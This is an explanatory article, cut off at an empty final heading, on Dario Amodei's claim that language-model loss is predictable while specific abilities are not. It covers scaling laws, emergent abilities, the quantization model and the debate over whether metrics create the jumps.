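# Dario Amodei on predictable loss and unpredictable abilities in scaled-up AI models

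## What Amodei said in 2023 and what he has said since

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He previously worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed how much language models improve just by being made bigger. On 8 August 2023, the Dwarkesh Podcast released *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a two-hour interview in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how much of that improvement anyone can predict. Amodei answered that a model's average error is very predictable but its specific abilities are very hard to predict, and he compared this to the weather.

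Amodei's answer takes less than forty seconds. It bears on a dispute researchers were already having about "emergent abilities", which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Understanding his claim requires three terms.

### Token, loss and scaling law

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability.

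The loss is the model's average error in predicting text, and lower is better. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If p was one half, the loss is 0.69. If p was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6, and if the model was certain and right, it is zero. Researchers then average over many tokens, and Trott explains in *How a model got its weights* that each point on a loss curve typically reflects an average across many contexts. The text includes recipes, court rulings, computer code and some arithmetic, and every token counts equally, so the loss measures how well a model predicts text in general and doesn't measure any one skill separately.

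A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power that goes into training. The best-known ones come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper with Amodei as its last-listed author. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that when data and training time are not the bottleneck, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

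L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, with N₀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

This is a power law, so multiplying the model's size by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Each doubling of the parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and about 1.99 for one with ten billion, which means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token rises from roughly 9 percent to 14 percent. These numbers are specific to one dataset and one way of cutting text into tokens, but the power-law form is more general. Kaplan and colleagues also found power laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

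People were impressed by how well the formulas fit. The trend in model size held over six orders of magnitude and the trend in computing power over eight. A developer can therefore train a few small models, draw a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it. The paper's caveats include the lack of a solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, which makes it hard to tell when to trust them. The paper also notes that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and gives a rough estimate that the laws would break down at or before about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

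### What Patel asked and what Amodei answered

Patel had opened the interview by asking why scaling works. Amodei replied that it is "almost entirely an empirical fact" and offered some ideas from physics that he admitted were hand-waving. Patel then noted that the loss falls smoothly from one Claude model to the next, and asked whether Anthropic could at least say "here is the loss at which this ability will emerge", or say where a given circuit (a group of components in the network that together do one job) will form.

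Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Patel was asking how loss translates into abilities, which the laws don't cover.

Amodei said that a model's loss, which he also called a "statistical average", is "super predictable", sometimes "even to several significant figures", a precision he said is not seen outside physics. But he said that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict." He recalled wondering, while working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, when models would learn arithmetic and when they would learn to code, and said the change is sometimes "very abrupt". He compared this to the weather, whose "statistical averages" can be predicted, while "the weather on one particular day is very hard to predict."

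Amodei drew the coding example from experience. A month later, in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, he said that GPT-3's ability to write simple programs in Python had "really surprised" him. His team had done nothing to bring this about. They had scraped the web, and between 0.1 and 1 percent of the text happened to be Python. Loss is averaged over all the text, so such a small share has little effect on it, and Amodei could have learned almost nothing about GPT-3's programming ability from even an exact forecast of its loss.

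He made the same distinction elsewhere in the interview with Patel. When Patel asked whether models might be superhuman at valuable work while lagging in other ways, he said that one can more or less predict the basic scaling laws, but that the "more granular stuff" people really want to know is "much harder to know". When Patel later asked how AI would fit into the economy, he said the scaling laws were very predictable but called his own record at predicting commercial effects "terrible". Near the end, he said he had once expected cognitive abilities to be more connected, with something like a single secret behind them, but that instead "the model just learns various things at different times."

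### Three claims in one answer

Forty seconds of talk hold three separate claims, and each could be true or false without the others.

One of these claims is that the loss is predictable. It is the best supported of them, but the forecast holds only for a given way of building and training models, a condition Amodei did not state. Danny Hernandez, who worked on scaling at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave an example of a change in method that same month in an interview with Greenberg (2023), *How quickly is AI advancing?*. The 2020 paper had recommended very large models trained on relatively little text, and developers followed it for several years. The Chinchilla project then showed that they should have trained for longer, a correction that Hernandez estimated gave three to four times more value from the same computing power. Amodei told Patel half an hour into their conversation that the scaling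 laws were "starting to bend", as several companies' published documents already showed. A curve that bends can still be predictable if the formula allows for the bend.

Amodei also said that some abilities arrive abruptly, rising sharply over a small range of scale. He said this happens "sometimes", so a few clear cases are enough to make the claim true, however many other abilities improve gradually. He qualified the claim in his next answer, on addition, by describing a gradual process underneath the sudden one.

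The last claim is that the timing of specific abilities is hard to predict, and this one is not qualified by "sometimes". Unpredictability is easily confused with abruptness, but the two are different. Water on a stove starts boiling suddenly, yet you can predict when by using a thermometer. An exchange rate can move in tiny steps without anyone being able to forecast it. So evidence that an ability grew gradually doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it, and a sudden jump doesn't prove that nobody could.

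The word "when" is also ambiguous. Patel asked at what *loss* an ability would appear. Forecasting the calendar date is harder, because it also depends on how much companies spend and how fast chips improve. And "very hard" is weaker than "impossible"; later in the same interview, Amodei forecast two to three years ahead that models would be able to help with biological attacks.

### Weather and seasons

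"Weather versus climate" is a fair paraphrase of Amodei's comparison, since climate is roughly the statistical average of the weather. It should not be presented as a quotation, because the word "climate" does not appear in the published transcript and "weather" appears only in this one answer.

Amodei and twenty-nine others at Anthropic had already made nearly the same comparison in February 2022, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). They argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities. They explained that both can be true because "daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages", since a single reading can vary much more than an average of many. They supported this with three examples of sudden abilities, including three-digit addition in GPT-3.

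Their paper also explains the reasoning behind the image. Any specific task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance barely moves. As an invented example, suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving those answers a probability of one in a thousand to giving them near certainty. The loss on those tokens drops by 6.9, but the average loss over all the text drops by only 0.00007.

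Kaplan and colleagues had made a related point in the closing discussion of the paper that made the scaling laws famous. They wrote that smooth growth of the whole economy "provides no indication of the specific technological developments" behind it, and that a smoothly improving loss may likewise hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Amodei had therefore put his name to the contrast twice before he gave it to Patel, first with the economy and then with the weather. This way of thinking was common at Anthropic. In its policy memo on *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), the company told lawmakers that developers cannot say precisely what new behaviors will emerge as they scale up. Hernandez, in his interview with Greenberg sixteen days after Amodei's appeared, said that a graph of the loss, "or a big average of benchmarks", is "beautiful and straight",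 while the graphs for individual tests are noisy and much harder to extrapolate.

The weather comparison explains how an average can be smooth even when its parts vary unpredictably. It fits less well in that a hot day may be followed by a cold one, whereas once a model has an ability, its successors usually keep it. The first frost would be a closer match, since it is nearly certain to come but its date is hard to predict. Amodei did not mention that forecasters predict the weather quite well a few days ahead. They do this by measuring conditions in much more detail than a seasonal average gives, and it is an open question whether measuring something more detailed than the loss could make abilities similarly predictable.

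### What he said in 2026

Amodei returned to the podcast in February 2026. Patel began *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* by asking what had changed most since they last talked. Amodei said that the underlying technology had gone "about as I expected it to go", plus or minus a year or two. He said models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. But he added, "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code", where he said models had gone beyond the professional level.

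This applies the 2023 remark to his own record. He got the broad trend about right but did not foresee which skill would advance fastest. The evidence is weak because it rests on his memory of what he expected, and "direction" is vaguer than a missed date. But it fits with his surprise at GPT-3's ability to write Python, and he had no particular reason to admit the mistake.

In the same conversation he described having more success forecasting AI coding once models could already write code. Eight or nine months earlier he had said that AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code within three to six months, and he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers. He called that a very weak criterion, far short of AI doing 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks. The forecast was also easier than the kind Patel had asked about in 2023, because it concerned how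 fast an existing ability would spread and improve rather than when a missing one would appear.

In 2023 Amodei said the loss in the first stage of training was predictable but specific abilities were not. By 2026 developers were following that stage with a large second one, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success. Patel objected that no public scaling law existed for this second stage. Amodei replied that the scaling looked just the same. He said other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic was seeing this on a wide variety of tasks. A contest score measures a specific ability, so if he is right, at least some abilities that developers train for directly have become predictable. Abilities nobody aimed for, such as GPT-3's ability to write Python,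 would still be hard to predict.

Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in January of the same year. He describes the scaling laws as the observation that models become "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as developers add computing power and training tasks. He adds that behind the swings of public opinion there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Lockwood quotes that sentence in a set of reading notes and comments that scaling laws are "jagged at the micro level but smooth at the macro level". In Lockwood's view, this reinterprets the laws the way people reinterpreted Moore's law, the old rule about the steady improvement of computer chips, so that it would still hold.

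On a generous reading, the January sentence is compatible with "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict", because one can be confident that a skill will improve without knowing when it will become good enough to matter. But "essentially every" is a stronger claim than that. In the same month, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while the loss can follow a smooth power law, some individual tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse.

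Amodei made the boldest version of the claim in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he argues for binding regulation of the most advanced models. He writes that AI's scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". He links the words "scaling laws" to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which does not contain this prediction.

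It differs on which quantity rises or falls. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on held-out web text and a few other collections, such as books and Wikipedia. They expected larger models to perform better, but listed whether a lower loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks" as a question still to investigate.

It also differs on the shape of the curve. Their law for computing power is a power law with an exponent of 0.050, and they say that power laws mean diminishing returns. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. If computing power grows exponentially, say tenfold every year, the loss also shrinks exponentially, by about 11 percent a year. But that yearly decline depends on spending continuing to grow, and it still describes only the loss.

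The June sentence may still describe the world accurately. Amodei points out that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies, and he lists similar gains in biology, mathematics and law. These observations about abilities are good grounds for saying that general capabilities have risen very fast, but the 2020 paper has no formula for calculating cognitive capability from computing power.

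"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", the 2022 paper with the sentence about weather, would have been a better link. In it, Ganguli and colleagues use "general capability scaling" to mean that loss falls predictably and that lower loss tends to go along, on average, with better performance on many tasks. A footnote adds that this does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task.

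## The case that abilities really do arrive suddenly

Arithmetic was one of the abilities Amodei had in mind when he told Patel that the change is sometimes "very abrupt". The best-known evidence comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. Anyone who extended the flat, near-zero trend from the models below 6 billion parameters would have predicted that the largest model would fail too.

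"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives two more examples. DeepMind tested its Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. The small models scored under 30 percent, and the full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60 percent. Google trained a series of models to write computer programs, and the share of generated programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 percent as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought very little improvement. The final gain was small, and the larger model still failed most of the time, but the rise was steep because the model had only about doubled in size.

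### What Wei and colleagues counted

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly mean both. In practice, they looked for scores that stay near chance until the models reach a certain scale, then climb well above it. Complexity scientists use the word "emergence" differently, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that emergence in their sense doesn't require an abrupt change.

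Some of the 23 entries in the paper's main table are techniques that only help large models. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters.

The largest group of cases comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that Quanta Magazine says 450 researchers put together. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classified 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fit none of these descriptions. By this count, sudden improvement was slightly more common than smooth improvement. Quanta Magazine, however, reports that performance on most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly. The hand count is only a rough guide, because the sorters set no numerical cutoff for "near-random",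 saying that any cutoff would also have been subjective.

Wei later extended the list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, mostly by counting 51 MMLU subjects separately. Forty-four of those 51 first appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and the next smaller version had 7 billion parameters. The largest Gopher model was about 40 times the size of the second largest, and the largest GPT-3 model was about 13 times the size of the second largest. In each case the ability appeared somewhere between the two sizes, but the tests can't show whether it came all at once or built up gradually, because nobody trained models of the sizes in between.

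There is stronger evidence that these abilities were hard to foresee. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault, and suggested training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, beat chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's own developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a possible design flaw.

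Wei and colleagues also found no clear pattern in which types of BIG-bench task were emergent. Tasks involving emotional understanding or analogies were among the most likely to be emergent. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were, which surprised them given the GPT-3 results. Abilities also don't appear at a fixed model size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because Google had used better training data.

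Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. This complicates their case, because it means small models were improving in a way the scores didn't show. Schaeffer and colleagues built an objection on this kind of effect in 2023. Wei and colleagues had already argued that scoring couldn't be the whole explanation, since the jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests and under several scoring methods that give partial credit. They also couldn't tell from the falling loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

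### A formula for breakthroughs

BIG-bench's creators had a numerical measure of suddenness that doesn't rely on anyone's eye. They called it "breakthroughness" and paired it with a measure of steady improvement, "linearity". Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, give both formulas. One lines up the models from smallest to largest and takes the step in score from each to the next. Then

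breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / √(mean of the squared steps)

Linearity and breakthroughness are both negative if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst score does. They differ because breakthroughness uses the median step between scores, while linearity uses the mean, which a single large step can inflate. If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, every step is 20 and both measures equal 4. If they score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80, the median step is 1, so breakthroughness rises to 79, but the one large step raises the mean and linearity drops to about 2.

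The formulas use the order of the models but ignore how far apart they are in size. A task can therefore get a high breakthroughness score because the models' developers skipped the sizes where the improvement happened. The longer lists of emergent abilities have the same weakness.

### How a smooth average can contain a jump

All of this is compatible with a smooth loss curve because, as in Amodei's weather comparison, an average can change smoothly while its parts change abruptly. Suppose another hypothetical ability matters for one token in 100,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.000045.

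The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted predicts that a model with one billion parameters would get the same reduction from about 250,000 extra parameters, an increase of 0.025 percent. No one watching the loss would notice a change that small. Lowering the average loss by 0.1 would take about 2,200 such abilities, and if they arrived at different scales, the curve would look smooth.

But if the same ability had improved gradually over a hundredfold increase in model size, the average loss would have fallen by the same 0.000045. A smooth average is equally compatible with sudden and gradual changes in its parts, so it can't be evidence that the jumps exist. Showing that they do requires either direct observation of the parts or a theory that makes its own predictions.

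### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed such a theory. They took the name from Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete chunks, and their model rests on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given one or it hasn't.
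2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful first. Scaling up just means getting further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for these skills follow a power law, so a few are needed constantly and a great many only rarely.

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. The probability that a random token needs the kth skill on the list is

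p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the loss on a token is b before the model learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills has loss a on the tokens those skills cover and b on all the others. Adding up the share of tokens it can't yet handle gives an average loss of approximately

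L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The part of the loss that learning can remove therefore shrinks as a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model twice as large holds twice as many skills, and the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α. If instead a skill requires a minimum number of training examples, the loss follows a power law in the amount of data, with the smaller exponent α/(α+1).

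Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in real language models. With that exponent, the formula places a skill needed for one token in 100,000 about 4,000th on the list. A model with room for 3,900 skills would lack that skill completely and one with room for 4,100 would have it, but the removable part of their loss would differ by only 0.4 percent.

To check that the mechanism can work, they built an artificial task out of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even, and extra digits indicate which puzzle to solve. The puzzles' frequencies follow a power law with α set to 0.4, so the most common puzzle comes up far more often than the rarest. They trained small neural networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and the average loss fell roughly as a power law. On any one puzzle, though,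 the networks made almost no progress below a certain scale and solved it above that scale, and they learned the common puzzles before the rare ones. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies the same task and describes the same pattern, with a sharp drop in loss for each puzzle at its own scale.

These experiments show that a smooth power law can consist entirely of jumps, but Michaud and colleagues designed the puzzles to satisfy their assumptions, so the result may not hold for language.

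### Evidence from real language models

For real text, they used the Pythia models, an openly available family from the research group EleutherAI, and recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss dropped sharply at one size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. They say this is because predicting most tokens takes many skills at once, and they call such tokens "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes.

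This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since any gradual curve could be the sum of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and grant that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, which only repeated training runs with different random seeds could rule out.

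Their second test concerned how often each skill is needed to predict real text. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the range is wide enough to fit a loss exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so models with very different scaling laws would also have passed.

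Later work only partly supports the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it accurately predicts how the loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model that still treats skills as discrete but changes the assumption about how long each one takes to learn. Both models wrongly predict no gain from larger models when the second skill is needed half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The problems found so far therefore concern the timing of the skills.

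*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides the best support for hidden jumps. The researchers followed models during training instead of comparing different sizes. They split each change in the loss by example and by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. Because one token can belong to several groups, the method can handle tokens that require several skills to predict.

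When they grouped three-digit addition examples by their ordinary loss curves, they could see the model learning the different digit positions. Splitting by direction also let them see when it learned to carry a digit, which the ordinary curves had hidden. They also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English. However, they date a breakthrough to the moment when the loss curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The result is better evidence that models learn distinct skills at different times than that they learn each skill in a jump.

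Researchers still build on the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for developers short of text, on the reasoning that rereading the same text doesn't teach a model new rare skills. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the skills researchers extract from trained models often aren't anything a person would recognize as a skill. It also criticizes the quantization model for treating skills as independent.

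That second criticism matters for forecasting. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict a future ability by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. If they are right, even an ability that arrives in a single jump could be predictable. But frequency is enough to predict an ability only if skills don't depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. For example, a model may see many long additions and still be unable to do them until it learns to carry.

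## The case that the jumps come from how ability is measured

A model that carries correctly nine times out of ten will still get many long sums wrong, and a test that marks only whole answers gives it no credit for the correct digits. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring like this can make steady improvement look like a jump. On their account, a model's accuracy on each token rises smoothly as the model gets bigger, and the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

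### From tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test uses exact-match accuracy, so one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
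| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and adds about 80 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with a scaling law. If the loss on each answer token falls as a power of the model's size N, then for an answer of k tokens

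exact-match accuracy ≈ exp(−k · (c/N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. A ten-token answer is thus as hard to get right as a single token with ten times the loss. They admit that the tokens in an answer aren't really independent, since one forgotten carry can spoil several digits, but they find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

The formula also assumes that the loss on the answers falls smoothly, but scaling laws establish this only for the average loss over all text. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition give a rough idea of how much of the jump the scoring can explain. If every sum were three tokens, one per digit, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8 percent would correspond to 43 percent accuracy per digit, and the largest model's score of 80 percent would correspond to 93 percent. This rise is gentler, but per-digit accuracy would still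 more than double from one model to the next.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and its close relative InstructGPT on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, giving the models two solved examples beforehand. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when scored by exact match. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and performance improved steadily. Since the outputs were identical, only the metric can explain the difference. But they had only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, which is too wide a gap to show that improvement was smooth.

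For their second test, they applied the breakthroughness formula to BIG-bench's published results and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labeled list of emergent tasks, more than 92 percent of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the right option has the highest probability and zero otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore raises the grade from zero to one.

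They also rescored tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model, had shown jumps in multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

The 92 percent figure would be more informative with the share of *all* BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, because widely used metrics will show more jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some results will look like jumps by chance, because BIG-bench has so many combinations of tasks, metrics and model families. They put the total at about a million, although their figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families multiply to 88,000.

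For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a group correctly. This proves that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps seen in language models.

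The paper is more cautious than the public discussion of it. It explicitly says only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that large language models can't have them. But in Stanford HAI's 2023 announcement of the work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." According to CSET, the House Science Committee later described the emergent-abilities paper by Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

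### Amodei on addition

Amodei made a similar point right after his weather comparison. Patel asked what has happened inside a model when it suddenly knows addition. Amodei said that nobody knew, and that one could think of "circuits snapping into place". But he also cited evidence that the probability of the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in a thousand, long before the model gets the sum right. In many such cases, he said, "there's some continuous process going on behind the scenes", though he didn't understand it at all. He named no paper, so it is unclear whether he had Schaeffer and colleagues' work in mind.

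The climb he described is large when measured by the loss on the answer, which falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but an ordinary test would probably not show it. Suppose the test has 300 questions and the model picks each answer at random according to its own probabilities. At a success rate of one in a million, it will almost certainly get none right, and at one in a thousand, it still has a 74 percent chance of getting none right. A thousandfold improvement would therefore usually leave the score at zero. If the model instead always gives its likeliest answer, as in many tests, it can keep scoring zero until the right answer becomes likelier than every wrong one.

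Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, since a test can't measure a success rate much smaller than one divided by the number of questions. When they generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even when graded by exact match. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the same questions and increased the number of attempts. They gave small models up to 100,000 tries at each problem and stopped at the first success. Success rates of around one in 100,000, which ordinary tests record as zero, rose steadily with model size.

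Better measurement removed the apparent jump, but on some tasks the rise sped up in a way that their standard formula couldn't fit. Their method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time when there are four options.

### Replies to the argument

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict metrics are often the ones people care about. A user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 wouldn't help much in judging whether the model can add. CSET likewise notes that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose argument is about what causes the jumps.

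The more serious objection is that a curve can look smooth in hindsight even if no one could have forecast it. CSET points out that Schaeffer and colleagues developed their smooth metrics only after others had found the jumps. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict scores on strict metrics.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post from December 2023, illustrates the difficulty with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures height can see that the athlete is getting close. But many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, consist of a series of steps that must all go right. Researchers may not know how to break such a task into steps until some model has solved it,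 in which case they have no equivalent of height to measure beforehand.

Wei also argued that a smoother metric doesn't always remove the jump. When models transcribe English into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss on the correct answers has a large kink.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Later experiments support Wei on this last point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared their scores with their loss instead of their size. On 8 of 12 tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability they gave the right option on the two exams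 began to rise at about the same loss.

The Brier score started improving earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. For example, on questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages a Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, which is better, though it is no more able to identify the right answer.

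Patel had asked Amodei whether one could name the loss at which an ability will emerge, and 2.2 is such a number. But Du and colleagues found it by looking at models they had already trained, and it applies to their own mix of training text and their tokenizer. Scores also climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, rather than jumping.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found actual jumps by training the same model many times. Researchers usually train one model at each size, which hides any effect of luck. They trained 200 small models at each size, identical except for the random seed, on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success,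 while the share of runs that scored above 20 percent generally rose gradually.

There was also a real threshold. No run succeeded in the smallest models, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads select which earlier tokens to draw on.) Success became the usual result only in even larger models.

To check that exact match wasn't causing the split, they measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which is a continuous metric. The runs still fell into two groups.

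They then tried something closer to a real language model. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took the openly available Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different resets of the 500-million-parameter model for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 percent, the runs split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around or above 25 percent. The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the answers, but the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump across the 80 runs.

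Guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply with one of the four options. The experiment shows that models suddenly got better at following a format, but it shows much less about the knowledge MMLU is meant to test.

Their third task tested grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary will move "doesn't" instead. Three-layer models' scores clustered around 70 percent. Most six-layer models got everything right, but some applied the wrong rule every time and scored zero.

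Chance differences between runs can make bigger models look worse. On a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout. Wei had given curves that fall before they rise as a clear example of emergence, and had doubted that changing the metric would make them smooth. Separating the successful runs from the failed ones removes the dip, but averaging over many seeds doesn't.

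### What changes inside the model

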